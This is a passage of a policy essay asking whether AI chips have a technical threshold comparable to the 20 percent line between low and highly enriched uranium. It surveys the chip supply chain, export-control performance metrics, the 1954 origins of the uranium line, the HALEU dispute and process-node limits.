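# Whether AI chips have a technical threshold like the line between low and highly enriched uranium

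## The uranium line, the parts of an AI chip and the proposal to cap production

A proposed international cap on AI chip production would limit how many of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence the world's factories may make. People who want tighter control of these chips often compare them with enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb and which governments have regulated for decades. Governments treat uranium as possible weapons material if it contains 20 percent or more of the isotope uranium-235, and as reactor fuel if it contains less. Whether AI chips have a comparable threshold depends on how factories make them and what buyers do with them.

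### Enriched uranium

Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is slow and expensive because the two isotopes behave almost identically, and *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) calls it the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons.

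Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 percent or more. A typical power reactor uses fuel enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent, while weapon-grade material is usually enriched to 90 percent or more. The ordinary power industry does not need uranium in the wide range between these levels, so a government can ban HEU without affecting a plant that sells 4 percent fuel. An inspector can check the plant's compliance by sampling its product. Diplomats have for years discussed a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty that would end production for weapons, but they have made little progress, partly because states disagree about which materials and facilities it should cover.

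The line has limits even in the nuclear case. It applies to materials but not to the plants that make them, and operators can reconfigure a commercial LEU plant to make HEU. Plutonium, the other bomb material, has no such line. Weapon-grade plutonium is more than 93 percent plutonium-239 and reactor-grade plutonium roughly 76 percent, but the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that either will work in a bomb, so inspectors must safeguard every grade. AI chips, like plutonium, could turn out to have no such line.

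### From wafer to server

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for matrix arithmetic, the multiplying and adding of large tables of numbers that makes up most of the computation in modern AI. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres; Google's TPUs are another kind. The Nvidia H100, launched in 2022, is no longer the fastest, but researchers still use it as their unit of computing power.

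Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers send a layout to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a company that makes chips designed by others. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds up the circuit layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then remove or add material along that pattern. Older lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced ones use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can produce finer detail because its wavelength is shorter. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node. The industry names nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 3 nm), although no feature on the chip has exactly that size. According to Nvidia (2024), the H100 has 80 billion transistors, the switches that do the computing, and is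 made on TSMC's 4N process, a version of the 5 nm node.

TSMC cuts the finished wafer into dies, the separate pieces of patterned silicon. A processor die on its own would spend much of its time waiting for data, so an accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory companies make by stacking memory dies. Advanced packaging, mainly TSMC's CoWoS process, joins the processor and the memory stacks so closely that they work as one chip. A foundry can do this work itself or hand it to an OSAT, a company that packages and tests chips for others. Testing removes the defective parts. The finished H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and, according to Nvidia's datasheet, a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) of 3.35 terabytes a second.

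Server builders then mount up to eight H100s in one machine. The chips can share a task through interconnect, the links that carry data between them. Nvidia's link, NVLink, moves 450 gigabytes a second in each direction for every H100. Slower network cables join the servers into clusters of thousands.

Very few companies can do any of this. Notes to a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, describe the supply chain in 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC had around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processor dies, and made most AI chips on versions of its 5 nm node, probably in only two or three plants. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of EUV machines. Two or three companies dominated HBM, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *Domestic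 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the nuclear trade and finds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each sensitive item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59.

### Training, inference and total processing performance

Training creates an AI model. Chips run enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A frontier training run occupies a very large cluster for months. Answering one question takes far less hardware, though a company that serves millions of users needs many chips in total. The same accelerator can do both jobs, so proposals to restrict training while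 allowing inference usually depend on monitoring what the chips do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips for that reason.

Regulators need a single figure for a chip's speed, and the usual one comes from American export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines total processing performance (TPP) as

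TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, often twice as fast at half the length, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip still scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

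For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a table of numbers. The export rule counts only dense arithmetic, without the shortcut, which halves the speed to about 989 trillion. Since a datasheet already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, the rest is one step:

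989 × 16 = 15,824

The 8-bit figures give nearly the same result. Multiplying 1,979 trillion dense operations by 8 gives 15,832, and the difference is due to rounding. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100. Some authors round the speed up before multiplying, which is why the figure in the draft treaty of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is 15,840. The American rule of January 2026 on sales to China still uses the same definition of this measure, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

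TPP measures how fast a chip can work. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A thousand H100s working at half their rated speed would reach that limit in a little over three weeks. The limit would apply to how owners use their chips, whereas a production cap would limit how many chips are made.

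### Who compares chips with uranium, and why

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the comparison most directly in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they write that states should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They reason that both are difficult and expensive to make, and that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. Officials can also count and track chips because, unlike algorithms and data, they are physical objects. They want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need licences naming each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check that chips stay where the records place them, and firmware could disable a chip that had crossed a border without permission. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose a cap on production, and it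 urges the United States to build more chip factories at home.

Belfield borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. He expects this to work partly because chips become outdated quickly, so a country that lost access to new generations could not rely on a stockpile for long. This too limits who may buy chips, and total production could keep growing.

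A post on an online forum goes further and argues for banning or severely regulating faster SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") processors, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Ordinary laptop processors also contain SIMD circuits, although the post presents SIMD chips as a narrow class useful for video games, cryptocurrency mining and AI. The label would therefore not isolate AI chips without a further limit on speed.

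The closest proposal to a production cap appears in the notes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They favor letting production continue and monitoring every new chip. If it proved infeasible to monitor chips and prevent smuggling, they suggest banning all production of new AI chips, and they acknowledge that the world would then lose the value of those chips in harmless applications. A cap would fall between these two options by allowing production up to an agreed quantity.

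Many specialists reject the nuclear model altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer in reach to electricity than to a weapon. AI also lacks an excludable input, an ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may in time replicate the technology, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need. Finally, the value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects in similar terms to any arms control that counts and caps AI as if it were a class of weapons.

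Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and came to a milder view. Researchers often use the comparison to borrow concepts, learn from failures or open ambitious proposals to discussion, and the two technologies don't have to be closely alike for any of these purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also accepts that there are real parallels. AI chips and enriched uranium both have civil and military uses, need heavy investment, come in countable amounts and pass through a few suppliers. But chips emit no radiation that a border detector could pick up, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it without limit.

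Smuggling is a weaker objection to a production cap than to schemes that try to keep chips from particular buyers, because a cap would act at the factory, before there is anything to smuggle. The small number of producers also helps. A cap would still fail if a country outside the agreement built its own supply chain, and estimates of that danger differ. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page from the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, estimates that replicating the chain would probably take more than a decade, while AI Frontiers regards the present concentration as temporary.

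The point about degrees is harder to set aside, because if a chip's usefulness rises smoothly with its speed, a chip just under the limit is nearly as good as one just over it. But a continuous scale does not rule out a line for chips, provided that civil and dangerous uses cluster at different places along it. Uranium enrichment is also a continuous scale, but most reactors burn fuel enriched far below the level that bomb-makers prefer, and the 20 percent line between the two is based on weapon design.

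### Why a cap needs a definition

Suppose governments agreed to cap production at a million AI chips a year. An inspector at a TSMC plant would find wafers for phones, laptops and data centres, and would need a rule to tell which chips count. The rule has to separate capped chips, whose production the agreement limits, from permitted chips, whose production it does not. A rule that is too broad will restrict the supply of phones and games consoles, while under one that is too narrow, designers will offer chips that fall just outside it and buyers will make up for the lost performance by ordering more of them.

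The cap could cover only a small share of chips. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of all chips made on the leading process nodes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is confident that inspectors could stop AI chip production while letting phone chip production continue under monitoring, since the chips are visibly different even when made in the same factory. The notes to its draft treaty identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix circuits, but describe these as features of current designs, which will change.

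The size of the gap between the two classes depends on which hardware is compared. The same website says AI chips have tens to thousands of times the performance of ordinary consumer processors on AI work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, says in its *Summary* of their agreement that an H100 has only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The estimates most likely differ because the lower one includes the graphics cards in gaming computers. A thousandfold gap would leave ample room for a limit, but a threefold gap could disappear within a few product generations.

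Shared components also complicate a production cap. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated in 2026 that every 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips made for China could delay roughly 75,000 of its more powerful B200s, because both use the same stacks of HBM. This is an upper bound, since it assumes that memory makers cannot expand their output. If permitted and capped chips can also share components in this way, a factory could comply with the cap today and exceed it soon after a change of orders.

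A workable cap therefore depends on whether an inspector can measure some property that separates the chips an agreement would limit from those it would leave free, or whether the same production serves both.

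## Setting the tests: why the 20 percent line works for uranium

In 1954 American officials wanted to export research reactors without giving buyers the means to build a bomb, so they had to decide which fuel could go abroad. The 20 percent line came from that decision. They based it on both a fact of physics and a judgement about what reactor users would accept, and anyone who wants a similar line for chips needs to know how much each contributed.

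### Critical mass

A bomb needs a growing chain reaction, so each fission, or splitting of a nucleus, must cause more than one further fission on average. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the metal, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. A larger piece of metal has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, an appendix to a 2005 report by the US National Academies, gives it as 48 kg for a bare sphere of uranium-235. Weapon designers can reduce this by about half by surrounding the metal with a layer that reflects neutrons back, or to a quarter by compressing the metal to twice its normal density.

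Uranium-238 has the opposite effect because it absorbs many neutrons without splitting. As enrichment falls, the critical mass rises to make up for the lost neutrons, and at around 5 or 6 percent it becomes infinite. Below that level the metal absorbs neutrons faster than fission replaces them, so adding more metal doesn't help. A power reactor can still run on 4 percent fuel because water in its core slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. But a bomb depends on fast neutrons, so no quantity of ordinary reactor fuel will explode.

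Uranium's critical mass falls gradually as enrichment rises, with no abrupt change at 20 percent. It is smaller at 20 percent than at 10, and smaller still at 50, so someone had to decide how large a critical mass was large enough to make a weapon impractical.

### The 1954 memorandum

*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the decision to draw the line at 20 percent to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had promised in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. The policy directive that followed required exported fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but Hafstad pointed out that nobody had officially determined which enrichment levels met that requirement.

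Hafstad put the lowest enrichment that could support an explosion, even with an infinite mass, at about 5 percent. Information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory indicated that 10 percent uranium was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and he considered it "safe in any quantity". Between 10 and 20 percent he thought a weapon possible in principle, but only for a country that had enough material. He estimated how much with a formula for the smallest amount of uranium that could produce an explosion of one kiloton, the equivalent of a thousand tons of TNT:

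M = 2 / C<sup>1.7</sup>

M is the total mass of uranium in kilograms and C is the fraction of uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment, C is 0.2 and 0.2<sup>1.7</sup> is about 0.065, so M is about 31 kg. The last column below is each mass multiplied by its enrichment.

| Enrichment | Uranium needed for one kiloton | Uranium-235 it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | about 100 kg | 10 kg |
| 20 percent | about 31 kg | 6.2 kg |
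| 93 percent | about 2.3 kg | 2.1 kg |

A bomb-maker using uranium enriched to 10 percent needs almost five times as much uranium-235 as one using uranium enriched to 93 percent, because the extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. If uranium-238 only added bulk, the last column would be constant and the exponent in the formula would be 1. Hafstad warned that his formula was of limited use at low enrichments, and he did not apply the 100 kg figure as a limit on 10 percent fuel.

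His figures were cautious. The first nuclear weapons had yields of 10 to 20 kilotons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, now treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU as the amount that might be enough for a bomb. That is 4 to 12 times what Hafstad's formula gives for enrichments of 20 percent and above.

Hafstad chose 20 percent for the sake of the reactors; if weapons had been the only concern, 10 percent would have been the obvious limit. Research reactors in the United States ran on 93 percent fuel. A foreign reactor with 20 percent fuel would need only about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 to do the same work, and he did not expect this to add much expense or make the reactor much less useful. To offset the added risk, he proposed also limiting how much uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent a country could hold. The formula allowed 31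 kg at 20 percent enrichment. He thought even a country that held the full amount would need "the utmost ingenuity" to make a single one-kiloton weapon.

### How the mass limit disappeared

Hafstad expected most foreign buyers to want very small reactors, many of which could use fuel enriched to 10 percent or less. American companies instead sold several larger ones, modelled on a test reactor in Idaho. Each typically held 20 to 30 kg of 20 percent uranium in its core. Once the operator had refuelled and stored the spent fuel on site, the uranium at a single reactor could exceed the limit. Countries with more than one research site, such as Germany and Japan, would have passed it quickly.

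In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit too and began to export weapon-grade uranium. The formula would have allowed each country about 2 kg of it, too little to run any reactor in the megawatt range. Brown and Glaser report exports of almost 2.7 tons in 1967 alone and almost 18 tons in total by 1978. The Soviet Union also exported HEU. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials post *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the two powers used research reactors to build alliances and sent HEU fuel to about forty states without nuclear weapons.

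India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made proliferation an urgent concern again. The United States returned to the 20 percent limit for new reactor exports, and in 1978 started a programme to develop low-enriched fuels for research reactors. An international study led by the IAEA concluded in 1980 that 20 percent was internationally recognised as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. Nobody brought back the mass limit, and the IAEA now classes all uranium below 20 percent as needing further processing before it can be used in a bomb, although Hafstad had reached that conclusion only for fuel up to 10 percent.

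Domestic rules in the United States developed in the same way. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) report in *Science* that the Atomic Energy Commission exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to below 20 percent from its security rules, and that its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted the same limit in 1979. The reasons remain classified. They suggest that regulators saw little danger in the small amounts that research reactors used, and that the regulators' industry advisers expected a future of plutonium-fuelled power stations, which would have made any risk from 20 percent uranium look minor.

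The 20 percent line has since gained a justification that Hafstad did not use. Fuel with less uranium-235 contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium inside the reactor. Lowering the enrichment therefore reduces the risk that the uranium will be used in a weapon, but increases the risk that the plutonium will be. In *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion*, Glaser (2005) estimated both risks for fuels ranging from slightly enriched to weapon-grade, and found that the overall risk is lowest at an enrichment just under 20 percent. His result applies to research reactors and does not show that a tonne of 19 percent uranium is harmless.

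### Separative work

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) correctly states that uranium at 20 percent has already had about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapon grade. This is often given as the reason for the 20 percent line, but it does not explain why 20 percent was chosen.

Enrichment plants count their effort in separative work units (SWU). An operator feeds in uranium and gets two streams out, the enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails. The work depends on the mass and concentration of each stream:

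SWU = P × V(x<sub>P</sub>) + W × V(x<sub>W</sub>) − F × V(x<sub>F</sub>)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. V is higher for nearly pure uranium-238 or uranium-235 than for an even mixture of the two, so the sum measures how far the plant has sorted the isotopes.

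To make 1 kg of 90 percent uranium by way of 20 percent, the plant first needs about 4.63 kg of 20 percent material. With tails at 0.3 percent, each kilogram of that takes 47.93 kg of natural uranium and leaves 46.93 kg of tails:

0.832 + 46.93 × 5.771 − 47.93 × 4.869 ≈ 38.3 SWU

For 4.63 kg the total is about 177 SWU. In the last step the plant turns the 4.63 kg into 1 kg of product and 3.63 kg of remainder. If the operator stops when the remainder is back at the concentration of natural uranium, and can go back into the plant as feed, the step takes

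1.758 + 3.63 × 4.869 − 4.63 × 0.832 ≈ 16 SWU

So about 92 percent of the 193 SWU comes before the 20 percent mark. If the operator also strips the remainder from the last step down to 0.3 percent, the split is 174 SWU before the mark and 18 after. The last step takes little work because the plant has already discarded nearly all of the more than 200 kg of natural uranium it started with, and little material is left to process.

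The same arithmetic for reactor fuel shows why the line cannot be based on effort. Producing one kilogram of 5 percent uranium takes 7.2 SWU, and a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium requires almost 21 kg of this 5 percent material, so about 150 of the 193 SWU have been done by the time the uranium reaches 5 percent. Going from 5 to 20 percent takes another 27 SWU. The effort curve has no bend at 20 percent, and if danger were measured by work done, ordinary power-station fuel would look alarming.

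The line also doesn't depend on separate factories, since a fuel plant can switch to HEU. By the National Academies' figures, a plant that supplies one large power reactor does 144,000 SWU a year, or roughly 390 a day. A year's work would be enough for about a dozen simple bombs, each using 60 kg of HEU. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium enough for one weapon. To make that much, the plant would need about twelve days starting from natural uranium, or about one day starting from 20 percent material, not counting the time to reconfigure it. Breakout time is specialists' term for the interval between deciding to break a limit and having a significant amount of material. A stock just below the line makes it much shorter, so inspectors have to watch the plants as well as the product.

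### The dispute over high-assay fuel

For decades few people had a reason to question the 20 percent line, because hardly anyone used uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent in bulk. That has begun to change because many designs for small or advanced reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which most participants in this debate define as 10 to 20 percent uranium-235. Designers tend to choose 19.75 percent, just below the limit. One of these reactors may hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU, compared with tens of kilograms in a research reactor. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that estimated supplies may not meet demand in the near term.

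Kemp and colleagues argue that a government or terrorist group could make a practical weapon from uranium enriched above about 12 percent. They put published data into a formula from the wartime bomb project that estimates a weapon's yield from its size and how fast the neutrons multiply. By this estimate, a weapon containing several hundred kilograms to a tonne of 19.75 percent enriched uranium would match or exceed the 15-kiloton yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A tonne of uranium metal forms a ball 46 centimetres across, and a weapon built around it might still fit in a delivery van or a boat. Kemp and colleagues want the US weapons laboratories to study the question again, and expect this to lead to a lower limit of 10 to 12 percent for power reactors. Larger amounts of uranium enriched above that limit would need the same protection against theft as weapon-grade material.

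Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, doubt that the formula works for such dilute uranium, because the reaction may be too slow. The neutron population must multiply by a factor of about e<sup>53</sup> to release a kiloton of energy. In weapon-grade material it grows at a rate of 100 or more per microsecond, so this takes about half a microsecond, and the metal stays compressed throughout. In their simulations of 19.75 percent uranium, the rate never exceeded about 25, and under less generous assumptions it was closer to 5. At 5, the reaction would need more than 10 microseconds, about as long as the compression lasts, so the metal could spring back before releasing much energy. They also show that the formula predicts a 50-kiloton explosion from ten tonnes of 6 percent uranium, which can barely sustain a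 fast chain reaction.

This weakens the 15-kiloton estimate but does not show that a weapon is impossible. At their upper rate of 25, the reaction would take about two microseconds, and in their simplified example a device could in theory explode at a rate of 16. They accept that settling how difficult such a weapon would be requires classified information.

Both sides also cite J. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos for most of the period from the war to 1973. Kemp and colleagues report that he told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was usable in weapons. Cosgrove and Read quote more of the passage, in which Mark said that one could imagine such a device on paper but that the penalties in the design were "quite tremendous". At the same hearing, he was open to 50 percent fuel in research reactors. His testimony supports the view that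 danger increases gradually between 10 and 20 percent and beyond, and offers little support for a sharp limit.

The other disagreement is about how a lower limit would affect reactors. The *Science* article predicts only modest economic consequences for many reactor designs, citing the proceedings of one workshop on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read reply that fast reactors, which don't use water to slow neutrons, need uranium enriched above 12 percent to work. Their builders would have to abandon them or switch to plutonium, which would do little to reduce the risk of proliferation. Some of the smallest reactors of other types would also become unworkable.

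The American Nuclear Society (2024) responded that research reactors had run on such fuel for more than sixty years without any evidence of attempted diversion, and it objected to the United States moving an international threshold on its own. The safety record is real, but it comes from reactors that held small amounts of the fuel. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel made this point when the dispute returned to the letters page of *Science* in January 2025, and added that the existing standards date from when quantities were that small, as Maize reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*.

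Both camps wanted an official assessment. In January 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons programme, announced that it was "finalizing plans" to commission one from the National Academies (NNSA 2025). No such report appears to have come out by October 2026. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, cites published national laboratory reports that describe direct use in weapons as impractical but not impossible. He proposes the strictest level of protection for any quantity containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kg of fuel at 19.75 percent enrichment. That would restore a mass limit, though it would be about three times as high as Hafstad's and would be used to set how securely owners must guard the fuel.

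American regulators have since moved some way in this direction. In June 2026 the NRC proposed new security rules for nuclear sites. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the NRC now recognises that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed and would require its owners to protect it better. Lyman works for that organisation and has argued for such a change for years, so it has a stake in this reading, but its statement condemns most of the proposal's other changes. The boundary between LEU and HEU would stay at 20 percent.

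### Why plutonium has no line

Hafstad could look for a safe grade of uranium because one of its two main isotopes cannot sustain a fast chain reaction. Plutonium has no such isotope. The National Academies give a bare-sphere critical mass of 10 kg for plutonium-239, the isotope weapon-makers prefer, 37 kg for plutonium-240 and 89 kg for plutonium-242. Because all three masses are finite, no mixture of these isotopes is safe in the way that 4 percent uranium is.

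The less desirable isotopes do make a weapon harder to build. Plutonium-240 spontaneously emits about a million neutrons per kilogram every second, while uranium-235 emits fewer than one. Those neutrons can start the reaction before the parts of the bomb have come together. This rules out the simplest design, which fires one piece of metal into another. According to the National Academies, an implosion, in which explosives crush the metal from all sides, is fast enough to overcome the problem with virtually any mix of plutonium isotopes. The US government has tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

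Governments therefore control plutonium by quantity and by process. A large power reactor discharges 220 to 270 kg of it a year, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a first bomb. The plutonium leaves the reactor mixed with intensely radioactive waste and can only be extracted in a reprocessing plant, so inspectors concentrate on those plants and account for what comes out. An owner of surplus HEU can blend it with uranium-238 and sell it as reactor fuel, but blending plutonium with other plutonium achieves nothing comparable. If AI chips turned out to resemble plutonium, the parties to an agreement would have to count all of them, regardless of speed.

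### Six tests for a threshold

The history of the uranium line suggests six requirements that a threshold has to meet before an agreement can rely on it. The right-hand column restates each for a limit on chip production.

| Test | What the threshold must ensure | The same requirement for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The dangerous use is impractical with items below the line | Developers cannot practically train frontier models on permitted chips |
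| Quantity | Piling up items below the line does not make the dangerous use possible | Buying many more permitted chips does not replace the capped ones |
| Civil cost | Ordinary users lose little if they stay below the line | Phones, games consoles, laptops and everyday computing need few capped chips |
| Measurement | An inspector can tell from the item which side it is on | An inspector can classify a finished chip without trusting its maker |
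| Upgrade | Moving an item across the line later takes a plant that others can detect | Owners cannot quietly turn permitted chips into capped ones |
| Stability | The line stays in the right place as technology changes | New designs and better algorithms do not soon make the limit obsolete |

How well uranium passes the separation test depends on its enrichment. Power-station fuel fully passes, because a chain reaction of fast neutrons dies out in it. Hafstad and Los Alamos saw no practical weapon at enrichments up to 10 percent. The dispute over HALEU concerns the upper part of the permitted range, from about 12 to 20 percent, where a weapon would be very difficult but perhaps not impossible. The line is useful in practice because the gap between power-station fuel and weapon-grade uranium is wide. An agreement could have set its limit at several places in that gap and worked nearly as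 well.

Quantity is a separate matter, since an item that is useless alone can be dangerous in bulk. Uranium fuel enriched to 4 percent is a rare exception. Its critical mass is infinite, so a country with a million tonnes is no closer to an explosion than a country with one tonne, unless it enriches the fuel further. Between 10 and 20 percent, the critical mass is finite. Hafstad knew this, so his rule included a mass limit. Losing that limit did little harm while civil users held only small amounts, but the limit matters again now that some reactors need tonnes of 19.75 percent fuel.

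The 20 percent limit put little burden on power reactors from the start. It was harder on research reactors, but most of them could manage. Some users, including naval reactors and some reactors that make medical isotopes, still use fuel above the line, and governments have had to work around them for decades. Whether civil users accept the limit also depends on more than physics. Between 1958 and 1978 the limit gave way because customers wanted better fuel and two governments wanted allies, though the physics had not changed. New reactor designs that use fuel just below the line could bring similar pressure, since lowering the limit to 10 or 12 percent would now burden civil users much more than it would have before anyone planned to use HALEU at scale.

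Uranium does very well on measurement. Enrichment is a ratio of two kinds of atom in a sample, so any competent laboratory should get the same answer whatever the owner has declared. The owner cannot change the ratio by relabelling the material or altering software.

How well uranium does on the upgrade test depends on who holds it. A power company with a store of reactor fuel, or a thief who steals some, cannot enrich it further without hundreds or thousands of centrifuges, and the National Academies note that a plant of that size is hard to conceal. A country that enriches uranium for civil use already has such a plant. In 2005, the annual capacity of the world's main civil plants exceeded what reactors needed by about 10 million SWU, enough to make 50 tons of weapon-grade uranium a year. The line works for such a country only because inspectors visit the plant and would notice if it started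 making a different product.

The line is physically stable, since critical masses are the same as they were in 1954 and no improvement in engineering will make 4 percent uranium explode. The practical judgement about the range just below 20 percent has held up less well. Kemp and colleagues point out that the computer tools for weapon design have spread around the world since Hafstad wrote, and civil demand has moved toward the limit over the same period. Even so, the 20 percent limit has lasted for seventy years, with one long lapse.

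## Testing process node and EUV lithography as the line

The chip industry sorts its products by process node, and governments already restrict the machines needed for the newest nodes, so a negotiator looking for a line would probably try node first. A node limit could work like the uranium limit only if phones, laptops and other civil products work well enough with chips made on older nodes than AI accelerators need.

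### What a newer node provides

A newer node lets a designer fit more transistors into the same area and run each one on less power, but the gain from one node to the next is moderate. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call (Chinese, English)* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said that A14, due in 2028, will run 10 to 15 percent faster than its predecessor, the 2 nm process, at the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. Its chips will also be close to 20 percent denser.

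Accelerators have improved much faster than that, because node is only one source of their speed. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, has 54 billion transistors on a 7 nm die. The H100 has 80 billion on a 5 nm-class die of almost the same size. The transistor count rose by half, but TPP more than tripled, from 4,992 to 15,824. Much of the difference came from better matrix circuits and from a power limit that rose from 400 to 700 watts. A node limit would still let designers make improvements like these.

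A formula shows how much EUV's shorter wavelength helps. For a row of parallel lines, the smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, is

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength, and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines put water between lens and wafer, a method called immersion, and have a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35. Their limit is about 36 nm. Standard EUV machines, at 13.5 nm and 0.33, have a limit of about 10 nm.

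A factory without EUV can still print finer patterns through multiple patterning, which splits one layer into several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. According to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by The Information, immersion DUV can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with several, but with more alignment errors and fewer working chips. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, the head of South Korea's semiconductor association calls EUV "effectively indispensable" below 7 nm. The obstacle is largely cost, so a government willing to lose money can push DUV further than a commercial foundry would.

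### Which products share a node

The table lists chips by node, with some older chips for comparison. Most of the 3 nm entries come from *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), and the nodes of several accelerators come from Epoch AI. The 5 nm row includes the improved versions of that process that TSMC sells as 4 nm.

| Node | Phones, laptops, consoles and cars | Servers and networking | AI accelerators |
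|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | Apple's top phone processors for 2026 (press reports) | | Compute dies of AMD's MI400 |
| 3 nm | Apple A17 Pro to A19 and M3 to M5; Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite; Intel Lunar Lake; some MediaTek car chips | Nvidia Vera processor; Tomahawk 6 and Spectrum 6 network switches | Nvidia Rubin; AMD MI350; Google TPU v7; Amazon Trainium3 |
| 5 nm | Apple A14 to A16, M1 and M2 | Nvidia Grace processor | Nvidia H100 and Blackwell; AMD MI300; Google TPU v6; Amazon Trainium2 |
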